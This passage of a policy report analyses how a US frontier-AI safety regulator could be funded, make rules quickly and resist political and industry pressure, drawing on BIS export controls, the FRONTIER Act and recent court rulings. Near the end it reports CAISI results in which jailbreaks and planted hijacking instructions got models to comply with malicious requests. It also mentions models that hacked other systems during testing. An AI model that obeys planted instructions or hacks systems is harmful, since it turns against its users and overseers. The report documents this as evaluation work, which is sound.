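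Fines are a worse source of funding. According to Roll Call (2026), Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April that penalties would cover the cost of new BIS agents. BIS imposed about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. But one company, Cadence Design Systems, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties in 2025, and fines normally go to the Treasury rather than the agency. If a safety regulator kept its fines, it would earn more by punishing violations than by preventing them.

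**Licensed private assessors** can pay their staff market salaries and keep those salaries off the federal budget. Bullock warns that auditors chosen and paid by developers compete to cause the least trouble unless federal rules prevent it. The savings would also be partly offset if the regulator repeated one release review in four to check the assessors' work, because it would still need six of its 24 release reviewers, and the assessors could hire them away. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with roughly five frontier labs, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing.

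### One pool of experts or two

Few people can test a frontier model well, which is a good argument against having two agencies compete for them. Each agency would also need secure computers and security clearances for its staff, and developers would have to explain the same model twice.

This argument supports keeping model experts together, but not keeping them at BIS, which never had many. Its engineers classify goods and judge license applications, and the June letter to Anthropic cited no technical test. Giving model oversight to a safety regulator would therefore take little expertise away from export control. Moving the investigators would cost much more. BIS's enforcement unit had a $122 million budget in fiscal 2026, almost four times the base estimate for the whole safety regulator. The unit's agents also pursue cases about firearms, aircraft parts and machine tools.

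Both agencies would need specialists in chips and data centers who could estimate a cluster's output or spot false usage logs. They could share a small team, but GAO's audit suggests that voluntary cooperation wouldn't be enough. Only a few Defense and Energy staff had access to the BIS site containing reports on foreign buyers, and reviewing officials sometimes recommended denying a license just to start the dispute process, in which BIS shares more information. A statute creating a shared team should give its members direct access to both agencies' records.

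## Making and changing the rules quickly enough

Even a well-staffed safety regulator could enforce few detailed requirements until it had written them into rules, and developers may release many models in the meantime. BIS can put an export rule into force on the day of publication, but a new regulator following the ordinary US procedure would usually need more than a year to finish a rule.

### Two ways to make a rule

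The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 statute, governs how federal agencies make rules and how courts review them. Under its usual process, called notice and comment, an agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers them and publishes a final rule. ECRA exempts BIS from most of the APA, including its provisions on rulemaking, formal hearings and judicial review (50 U.S.C. § 4821, *Administrative procedure*, 2024). The main exception is that a company facing a civil penalty still gets a hearing.

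| Step | Export rule under ECRA | Safety rule under the APA |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | BIS, usually with other departments | The regulator |
| White House review | For significant rules | For significant rules, up to 90 days or longer with an extension |
| Public comment | Optional, often after the rule takes effect | Required, typically 30 to 60 days |
| Answering comments | Optional | Required for every important objection |
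| Second White House review | None, if BIS skips the proposal | Up to 90 days again |
| Taking effect | Immediately, if BIS chooses | 30 days after publication, or 60 for rules with large economic effects |
| Lawsuits | Constitutional claims and clear breaches of the statute | Those claims, plus poor reasoning or procedure |

Suppose the regulator takes 60 days to draft a proposal and 60 to answer the comments. If every other step takes the longest time in the table, the rule takes effect after 60 + 90 + 60 + 60 + 90 + 60 = 420 days, or about 14 months. A lawsuit could then suspend it for another year or more.

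BIS rarely has to worry about such a lawsuit. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a federal appeals court refused to suspend export restrictions on a Chinese textile company because the company probably couldn't show that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers. A safety regulator would have to meet a higher standard. Its rules would also be harder to defend in court since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told courts to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means instead of accepting any reasonable reading by the agency, as they had before.

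Congress can still explicitly leave a question to the agency. FRONTIER's July text directs the new Under Secretary to set criteria for when a developer has substantially modified a model, so a court should allow the Under Secretary some discretion in setting them. The text gives the Under Secretary no such power over the phrase "was trained", so a judge would decide whether that phrase covers a half-finished training run.

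ECRA's exemption applies to "the functions exercised under this subchapter", whichever agency exercises them. If Congress moved chip licensing to a safety regulator but kept it under ECRA, the regulator could make export rules as fast as BIS does now. The exemption would not cover rules for domestic training runs, because those would need a new statute. Congress could write a similar exemption into that statute, but courts would probably examine it more closely. They have long held that nobody has a right to trade with foreign countries, whereas a company using its own computers in the United States has stronger property and free-speech claims.

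The export statute that preceded ECRA also exempted officials from the APA, but the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* included a statement that Congress wanted rules to be proposed with "meaningful opportunity for public comment" where practicable. ECRA's exemption has no such statement.

### How long rules have taken

The AI Diffusion Rule was BIS's broadest attempt to control where advanced AI chips go. It sorted countries into three tiers, from close allies to adversaries such as China, and added a control on the weights of the most advanced models. The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, but companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it, according to GAO's legal decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions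 Aim to Protect AI* lists May 15 as the deadline for comments too, so BIS couldn't consider them all before companies had to comply.

On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. One version of the press release described the rescission as "announced" and another as "initiated". Commerce later told GAO that it had only begun rescinding the rule, which remained in the Code of Federal Regulations.

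BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The Diffusion Rule was still formally in place in mid-2026, and BIS planned to rescind it by the end of September, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

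BIS has replaced the old framework piecemeal. License requirements that predated it continued to apply. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them (BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)). A July rule gave the United Arab Emirates more favorable treatment. The closest thing to a new framework is the November 2026 rule on remote access, which BIS released 18 months after it stopped enforcing the old one.

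BIS had no compulsory comment period during those 18 months and little reason to fear a lawsuit. Staff turnover and a long government shutdown slowed the agency, but much of the delay probably came from officials deciding what policy they wanted. An exemption from the APA doesn't make officials decide faster, and a safety regulator under the same White House could face the same delay.

The ordinary procedure can take much longer. In March 2022, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. It gave the civilian cybersecurity agency two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it. The agency published its proposal in April 2024, slightly late, and missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology observed that the government still hadn't settled which incidents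 companies must report. A frontier AI law would raise the same problem, because several proposals rely on the term "critical safety incident".

The cyber rule would cover roughly 300,000 organizations, while a frontier AI rule might cover six. The AI rule should therefore be easier to write, but even rules for small industries can take years. In 2015, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided to write new emergency-planning requirements for small reactors, an industry with few companies. It published the proposal in May 2020 and the final rule in November 2023.

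| Rule | Interval | Months |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | In effect to abandoned | 4 |
| Its closest replacement | Old rule abandoned to remote-access rule released | 18 |
| Cyber incident reporting | Statute to proposal | 25 |
| Cyber incident reporting | Statute to June 2026, still without a settled definition | 51 |
| Small-reactor emergency planning | Proposal to final rule | 42 |

The figures aren't fully comparable, because BIS drafts most of its rules in private and that time isn't counted. The 18 months are the best guide to how long BIS needs to make a contested rule.

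### The deadlines in the 2026 bills

FRONTIER's July text would give the Under Secretary 180 days for each of three rulemakings, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. The first would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, and the second would govern the licensing of private assessors, called IVOs. The third would define which changes to a model or framework are large enough to trigger new duties.

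A regulator could meet the deadline if it took 45 days to draft a rule, 30 to collect comments and 60 to answer them, and if the White House used only 45 days for both of its reviews. The rule would take effect 30 or 60 days later. But a new office would have to write three such rules at once while still hiring. The cybersecurity agency, which already existed, took 25 months just to publish a proposal.

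FRONTIER's assessments would start later still, because an assessor can't apply for a license until the licensing rule exists. If licensing then takes 90 days and the first report is due six months later, the report would arrive about 15 months after the bill becomes law, even if the regulator meets every deadline. That isn't much sooner than under the SAFE draft, where most measures would start after 18 months.

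Hashim and colleagues say that delay is SAFE's biggest problem. In the meantime, the Secretary of Commerce could use the draft's early emergency orders. Like Lutnick in June, however, the Secretary would have no published criteria for when to stop a model. The bill could reduce this problem by listing a few interim criteria, such as test results showing that a model gives substantial help with a biological weapon.

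Developers release models much faster than regulators write rules. Anthropic released a public version of Mythos only about two months after the limited release. If six developers each released four major models a year, the figures used in the staffing estimate, they would release 12 in 180 days, 36 in 18 months, and 84 in the time the nuclear commission took to turn its proposal into a final rule. A rule that named particular tests or techniques would soon be out of date.

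Congress could make public reporting compulsory within two months and allow 18 months for testing standards. The Institute for Security and Technology considers reporting the easiest part of a federal system to set up, because developers already publish reports and Congress could borrow definitions from California's law. Testing standards would take longer because the government has no agreed way to measure loss of control or how much AI is speeding up its own development.

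The institute also warns against blocking state laws before a federal system works. Its warning was about a June proposal from OpenAI, but FRONTIER's July text carries the same risk. If the text's bar on new state requirements took effect immediately and the federal rules took three years, a state that found a gap in its law might be unable to fill it. The three leading bills of December avoid this by leaving stronger state laws in place.

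Agencies often miss deadlines, so a deadline also needs a consequence. In 1984, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste. If the agency missed the final deadline, companies could no longer put the untreated waste in landfills, which gave the industry a reason to want the standards on time. An AI bill could similarly impose a strict default rule, such as a 60-day wait before release, until the regulator publishes its own.

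### What speed costs

BIS can drop a rule as easily as it makes one. Its Affiliates Rule of September 30, 2025, extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its restricted lists, closing a loophole that let those firms buy through subsidiaries. Six weeks later, BIS suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade deal with China (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*).

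The rule would have returned automatically in November 2026. Days before that, BIS extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, without asking for comments, citing ECRA's exemption (BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026)). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had linked the extension to talks on a broader deal with China, according to the research firm Kharon. The exemption let BIS close the loophole quickly, but it also made the rule easy to use as a bargaining chip.

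To repeal an APA rule, an agency normally has to go through notice and comment again and give good reasons. In 1983, the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts, because the agency hadn't justified the change. A safety rule that survived its first lawsuit would therefore be fairly hard for the next president to remove.

It would be easier for a regulator to ignore a rule than to change it. Commerce announced in a press release that it would stop enforcing the Diffusion Rule. A year later, GAO decided that this policy was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. GAO's decision has limited practical effect because the law it rests on bars courts from enforcing it. FRONTIER's July text offers a better safeguard by letting state attorneys general who opt in seek penalties for many violations, so developers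 couldn't rely on the federal government's decision not to enforce the rules.

Companies also face legal risk when officials suspend a rule informally. The law firm Pillsbury points out that export violations have a five-year limitation period. A company that shipped chips in June 2025 without a license the Diffusion Rule required could in theory be penalized until June 2030, during the next president's term. It could argue that it had relied on the press release, but a cautious exporter might not want to depend on that defense.

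A regulator that skipped public comment to save time would also mostly consult the industry's few developers, because they know more about frontier models than anyone else. Public comments bring in smaller companies, academics and safety groups, and they give a court a record on which to uphold the rule.

The ordinary rulemaking procedure seems right for duties that should last, such as testing models before release or securing their weights. It is too slow for responding to a newly discovered danger or updating a compute threshold that better algorithms have made obsolete. A safety regulator needs faster procedures for those cases, but the rules it makes that way should expire.

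### Shortcuts that could survive in court

The APA lets an agency skip public comment for "good cause", when seeking it would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It can then issue an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, and consider comments afterwards. Courts read the exception narrowly. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), an appeals court accepted its use for aviation-security rules after the September 11 attacks. In *Sorenson Communications v. FCC* (2014), the same court rejected its use because the Federal Communications Commission had too little evidence that a fund was about to run out of money.

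A safety regulator would have a good case for issuing an interim rule without public comment if tests had just shown that a common training method gives models a dangerous ability and several developers were about to use it. It would probably lose if it argued only that AI develops quickly, since that would justify skipping comments every time. The interim rule should lapse after a year or so unless the regulator replaces it, so that it doesn't remain in the regulations unenforced the way the Diffusion Rule did.

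An agency with good cause to issue a rule quickly still needs the legal authority to issue it. On January 13, 2022, the Supreme Court allowed an interim rule requiring vaccination for many health workers because the agency had clear power to set health and safety conditions for hospitals. The Court blocked an emergency vaccinate-or-test rule for large employers because, in its view, the agency that issued it lacked the power to adopt so broad a public-health measure.

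A regulator can issue an emergency order against one developer without making a rule, but it must give the developer a fair hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a dangerous mine without a prior hearing. The law gave inspectors objective criteria and required an answer to companies' requests for temporary relief within five days.

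FRONTIER's July text has many of the same protections. Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent to wait. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets its conditions, and Congress receives a copy of every order. But the bill should set a five- or ten-day limit for its "expedited" hearing.

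A 45-day provisional order followed by two 90-day orders would last 225 days, longer than a 180-day rulemaking. The Secretary could therefore restrict a model while the regulator wrote a rule for similar ones. To prevent emergency orders from becoming a permanent substitute for rules, Congress could allow a second renewal only if the regulator had published a proposed rule.

FRONTIER would give emergency power only to Commerce, while the AI Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security issue shutdown orders (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)). Congress would also have to reconcile the two bills, because if both became law as written, a developer could dispute a Homeland Security order by arguing that only Commerce could issue it.

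Drug law offers a useful precedent for changing thresholds quickly. Chemists can slightly alter a banned drug to escape the list of controlled substances, much as a developer can avoid a threshold of 10^26 operations by training just below it. Congress therefore lets the attorney general list a substance temporarily, after 30 days' notice, to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. The listing lasts two years and can be extended for a third while officials complete the ordinary procedure. The Supreme Court upheld an earlier version of this power in *Touby v. United States* (1991).

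An AI statute could let the regulator lower the compute threshold by the same method, within a range that Congress sets. The order would probably survive a court challenge if the statute expressly allowed it and the regulator explained which models the old threshold did not cover. Without such a clause, the regulator would have to set a new threshold through ordinary rulemaking, with notice and comment.

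With so few developers, a regulator could also put many requirements in license conditions. A license is a decision about one company, so the regulator can add a new test to the next license without writing a rule for everyone. The Supreme Court has let agencies develop policy case by case since *SEC v. Chenery* (1947). Companies could object if the regulator imposed the same new condition on all of them with no basis in the statute. The regulator should also publish its conditions so companies can check for favoritism. Of the three leading bills, only the MONITOR Act has a release license that could carry such conditions, so its requirements may be the easiest to update.

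## Protecting the regulator's decisions from political and industry pressure

Fast rules and careful license conditions do little good if the president can respond to an unwelcome decision by firing the official who made it. Congress used to guard against this by creating commissions whose members the president could remove only for stated causes. The Supreme Court ended that protection for most regulators in June 2026, so a frontier AI regulator would need other safeguards against political pressure, as well as protection from the companies it oversees.

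### How the Supreme Court ended removal protection

In 1933, President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), to replace him with someone more sympathetic to his policies. The FTC's statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), a unanimous Supreme Court held that Congress could impose this limit because the FTC's work was mainly "quasi-judicial" and "quasi-legislative" rather than executive. Congress later created many more commissions with similar protection.

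The Court later narrowed the rule. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), it refused to extend removal protection to the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. It did the same for the head of a housing finance agency in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), as Ballotpedia recounts. A single AI administrator with significant powers therefore could not have relied on this protection even before 2026.

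In 2025, President Trump dismissed members of several commissions without citing any of the permitted causes. One was Christopher Hanson of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an agency whose statute lists the same three causes as the FTC's. Lower courts reinstated some of the dismissed officials, but the Supreme Court suspended those rulings while the cases continued. In its May 2025 order on two labor boards, the Court distinguished the Federal Reserve as a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity", according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*. On September 22, the Court issued an interim order in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2025) that kept FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter out of office, and it agreed to hear her case.

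In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the FTC's removal protection violates the separation of powers, and it overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed to the FTC's executive powers to write binding rules, to investigate companies and decide cases against them in-house, and to sue them in court. A regulator that licensed training runs and punished violations would have much the same powers, so the president could dismiss its leaders at will.

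The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day. It upheld the governors' removal protection by five votes to four because the Federal Reserve follows the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes this as the only exception so far for high-level executive officials. An AI regulator would have no comparable predecessor from the founding era.

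The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) points out that the Court didn't address inferior officers, who work under another appointed official. Earlier cases let Congress protect some of them from being fired without cause if they had limited duties and made no policy. An official who writes AI safety rules wouldn't fit that description, but a chief scientist who only certifies test results might.

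### The democratic case for presidential control

Roberts argued that voters can hold the government responsible only if they know whom to blame, so the one president they elect must be able to remove the people exercising presidential power. He added that commissions outside the president's control are still subject to politics, because they come to depend more on Congress. To support this point, he quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now a justice, who dissented in *Slaughter*.

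Removal protection can keep an official friendly to industry in office after voters have chosen a president who wants stricter enforcement. Humphrey's own case illustrates the risk. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in a concurring opinion that Humphrey seemed to owe his seat on the FTC mainly to party loyalty, and perhaps to close ties with lumber companies that had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation.

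The argument for accountability to voters is especially strong for AI. The question in FRONTIER's July text is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and no test can settle how much risk a country should accept for faster medical research. It is reasonable to want someone answerable to voters to make that decision.

If a White House aide asks the regulator to drop a review, voters may never find out, and an election three years later can't undo a catastrophe. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the Supreme Court majority had turned the president's duty to execute the laws into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

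Roberts's argument is also much weaker for technical findings than for decisions. Whether a model can help someone make a pathogen doesn't depend on election results. A sensible law would let an accountable official decide how to respond to a test result, but make it hard for that official to change or hide the result.

### What a commission could still count on

Congress could create a frontier AI commission whose members serve fixed terms, but the president could remove any of them early. The White House could also influence the commission's rules. In February 2025, Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their significant rules for White House review, with an exception for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. The order also made the president's and attorney general's interpretations of the law binding on agency staff.

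A commission would keep some procedural protection. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority vote, before a commission acts, but warns that either rule could slow or stop the agency's work. These rules would affect a power to license differently from a power to block.

A supermajority rule protects a commission from political dismissals much better if developers need its license to release models than if it can only block releases. Suppose a five-member commission needs four votes to act, and the president dismisses the two members from the other party. The remaining three can't decide anything until the Senate confirms a replacement. If developers need a license, they can't release new models in the meantime, so the president has a good reason not to dismiss the two members. If the commission can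 only block releases, developers can go ahead without review, which may be what the president wanted.

Congress could also separate testing from enforcement. The Supreme Court said that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its work, and distinguished investigating and informing from enforcement. An AI testing office could therefore sit in the legislative branch, as the GAO does, with a director whom the president couldn't dismiss. It could test models and publish its findings, but it couldn't license a training run or fine a developer. If a company refused access to a model, the office might need Congress's subpoena power.

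A drafter who includes removal protection anyway should consider what happens if a court strikes it down. The Supreme Court has usually removed only the invalid clause and left the agency's powers in place, as it did in 2010 with the board that oversees company auditors. Congress could therefore grant strong powers on the condition that the regulator is independent, and end up putting those powers under the president's control. It could prevent this with a fallback clause that reduces certain powers if the protection is struck down. More simply, it could grant only the powers it would trust any president to control.

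### The chip deals of 2025

BIS's leaders have never had legal protection from being fired by the president, and the 2025 decisions on Nvidia's sales to China show how exposed the agency's licensing is to political and industry pressure. In April, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. In July, the government reversed course. In August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would get licenses in return for 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China.

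The arrangement had obvious legal problems, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and ECRA forbids charging a fee for a license application. But Nvidia wanted the sales and had no reason to sue, and anyone else would have had trouble showing a court that the arrangement had injured them.

Few H20 sales followed, partly because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, with 25 percent going to the US government. The next month, the administration imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States. Chips made in Taiwan had to pass through the United States for testing before going to China, so the government could collect its share as an import tariff instead of an export tax.

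By May 2026, BIS had approved 879,000 chips for China. If they sold for an average of $25,000 and the government received a quarter of the revenue, it would collect about $5.5 billion, more than 12 times the budget BIS requested for 2027. The money wouldn't go to BIS, but it would give the government a financial reason to keep approving sales.

Moving chip licensing to a safety regulator would not have prevented the deal to grant licenses in return for payments, because a president could dismiss that regulator's head too. A clear ban on such payments would help more, provided Congress specified who could enforce it. Congress could let state attorneys general sue, for example, though a court would still ask how the deal had harmed their states.

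### Substitutes for removal protection in FRONTIER

The U.S. House text of the July FRONTIER Act contains several substitutes for removal protection, but most of them restrain the government only when it acts against a developer.

| Safeguard | In the July text | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Senate confirmation | None; the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary | The Senate can't question or reject a candidate |
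| Qualifications | None | The Secretary could choose someone with no technical experience |
| Fee funding | Fees cover the cost of registering large developers | The office's other work depends on annual appropriations |
| Published reasons | Required for final emergency orders, renewals and rescissions | The Secretary can decline to act without explanation |
| Reports to Congress | A copy of each order within three days; a report twice a year | Congress may not hear about warnings the Secretary rejected |
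| Inspector general | No special provision | Commerce's inspector general can investigate but can't reverse a decision |
| Court review | Final emergency orders | Almost no review of provisional orders that never become final |
| State enforcement | Reporting and assessment duties | States can't enforce emergency orders |

FRONTIER would exempt its Under Secretary from the Senate confirmation that other under secretaries of commerce need. The exemption is probably lawful as long as the Secretary supervises the Under Secretary's work, because the Constitution lets a department head appoint inferior officers. Congress would need to require confirmation if it wanted the Under Secretary to make decisions that the Secretary couldn't overrule. Confirmation would also let senators ask about industry ties, but a president could still dismiss the official later and install an acting replacement.

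A clause setting qualifications for the regulator's head would help only if it were specific. A bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would require the director of the federal AI testing center to have "the experience" to do the job, which would exclude almost no one. After Hurricane Katrina, Congress required the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to have emergency-management experience and at least five years of executive leadership. An AI bill could require experience in testing advanced models or running a safety regulator.

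Under FRONTIER, the Secretary must consult the Under Secretary before issuing an emergency order but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement. For a final order, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment only if Commerce has already published relevant testing methods, so a Secretary who published none would never have to prepare an assessment. Congress could close this gap by setting a deadline for publishing the methods and requiring the Secretary to publish the Under Secretary's advice.

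Under FRONTIER, a provisional order can last up to 45 days, and courts may review it during that time only if the developer raises a constitutional claim. If the Secretary never issues a final order, the developer may never get ordinary judicial review. The June restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a Secretary could impose a restriction of that length without having to defend the evidence in court. The developer could ask for a hearing within the Commerce Department, but the Secretary would choose the hearing officer and have up to 30 days to rule. Immediate but limited court review would be better, perhaps confined to whether the Secretary had any reasonable evidence of danger.

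Political pressure can also lead the Secretary to do nothing. If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary doesn't have to reply. Courts rarely order an agency to take enforcement action, as the Supreme Court explained in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), but they are more willing to enforce a specific duty with a deadline. Congress could require the Secretary to answer each warning in writing within, say, five days, send the answer to Congress, and publish a redacted version within a month.

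State attorneys general who opt in can seek up to $1 million a day for many reporting and assessment violations. But if the US attorney general sues over the same violation, the state's case must wait and can resume only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits. A federal official could therefore file a weak case and settle it cheaply. Giving participating states a right to object to the settlement would make this harder to do.

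Inspectors general and reports to Congress can protect the regulator only if other people are willing to act. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without giving Congress the advance notice and reasons that the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors general. Reports to Congress are useful only if a committee follows up. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in December 2026 House Democrats signaled plans to investigate AI companies after models hacked other systems during testing. Such an investigation could start from the regulator's regular reports.

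Employees are often the first to learn about political or commercial interference. FRONTIER lets members of the public report safety incidents confidentially, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the lack of a channel for whistleblowers to report violations of the law. A useful channel would cover employees of the developer, the IVO and the regulator, and protect them from retaliation.

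Trahan's revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, but without binding federal standards, a court would have less basis for judging the regulator's decisions. The clause on who appoints the regulator is the first to check in the bill's full text.

### Assessors paid by the companies they assess

An industry can capture its regulator without bribery if officials rely on companies for information, hope to work for them later, or spend so much time with their staff that they adopt the same assumptions. The evaluators whom the SAFE draft would place inside AI companies would face this risk, and rotating them every year or two would reduce it.

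FRONTIER's IVOs would also face direct financial pressure, because each very large developer would choose and pay the IVO that assesses it. If three IVOs shared six such developers equally, an IVO that lost one after a critical report would lose half of its income from them. Developers could also choose the IVO with the easiest assessment, because each IVO would propose its own tests and methods when it applied for a license.

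The bill includes some good protections. An IVO must send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes first. The Under Secretary can order a new assessment to check the findings, and GAO would report each year on the assessors' independence. An IVO can lose its license if models it approved turn out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. But revoking the license of one of three IVOs would leave two developers without an assessor, so the Under Secretary might hesitate to do it.

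In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, favors a competitive market of verifiers (IVOs) "accountable for real-world outcomes". Competition could produce better tests than a government rule that soon goes out of date, but FRONTIER weakens accountability by protecting licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Victims could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and they would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A careless IVO could lose its license but would not have to compensate victims.

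The bill sets stricter conflict-of-interest rules for the annual compliance audits of large developers than for IVOs. It bars developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other and forbids paying auditors based on the result, but it leaves the rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary. Congress should apply the same two bans to IVOs and stop them from selling other services to the developers they assess.

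Even under those bans, the developer could replace a strict assessor. Economists led by Esther Duflo tested a stronger remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the true figure was 59 percent. In the experiment, some plants instead got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that other inspectors might repeat their measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

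AI assessments involve more judgment than pollution measurements, and there are too few qualified assessors to assign them truly at random. But the Under Secretary could assign an independent verification organization (IVO) to each developer for two years, collect the fees, and pay the IVO regardless of its findings. The developer could object if the IVO had a real conflict of interest, but could not veto it simply because it disliked the choice.

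### A self-regulatory body under the SEC

In July 2026, one White House idea was to have a self-regulatory body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversee AI. The best-known US example of such a body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms. FINRA is funded by its members' fees and writes rules and disciplines firms, while the SEC approves most of its rules and can reverse its penalties.

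An AI version of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, could pay market salaries and update its tests quickly. But FINRA has so many members that no single firm dominates it, whereas six frontier developers could easily agree on rules that suited them. They might also adopt requirements that they already meet and smaller competitors would struggle to afford. The SEC has expertise in fraud and disclosure but would have to learn how to judge whether a training run is dangerous. Congress could reduce the risk of capture by giving people from outside the industry a majority on the board and letting a government safety regulator write a rule when the board refuses.

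The body might also have trouble stopping a release quickly. In 2024, a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC could review the decision, reasoning that a private organization probably can't hold that much government power on its own. By the same reasoning, if an AI body ordered a developer to shut down its main product, a government official would probably have to review the order before it took effect. After *Slaughter*, the president could almost certainly dismiss that official at will.

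## Connecting model testing to export controls inside the Commerce Department

A more modest option than creating a new regulator is to leave BIS's powers unchanged and have CAISI supply the technical judgment BIS lacks. CAISI already tests models, and both offices answer to the Secretary of Commerce. But no published procedure requires CAISI to tell BIS about a dangerous result, or requires BIS to respond to one.

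### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside NIST, an agency that develops measurements and standards but doesn't regulate. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute also tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with its British counterpart, and more than 280 organizations joined its consortium, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*.

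In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as the industry's main government contact for testing. A few days earlier, Lutnick had said that companies would want somewhere to have a model checked, but that "we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

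CAISI still studies cyber, biological and chemical risks. In October, the company Scale published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks that it made with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The center's current mission statement, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, adds several tasks more related to competition. The center is to compare American models with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in foreign models, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology by other governments. It also works on federal purchasing under an agreement with the General Services Administration.

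Congress funds CAISI but has never established it by statute, so a Commerce Secretary could close it without asking Congress. The center relies on NIST's general authority to study AI and develop voluntary standards, so it can't make a developer hand over a model. The House Science Committee's June bill, which passed unanimously, would establish the center by statute within NIST and cap the number of "critical technical experts" it could hire. Roll Call reported that the bill's sponsor, Representative Obernolte, proposed removing the cap and then withdrew the amendment.

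The mission statement lists Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies as evaluation partners, but not BIS, which is also part of the Commerce Department.

### What CAISI has measured

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best US model solved over 20 percent more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US reference models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than the US models to follow instructions that an attacker had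 planted to hijack them.

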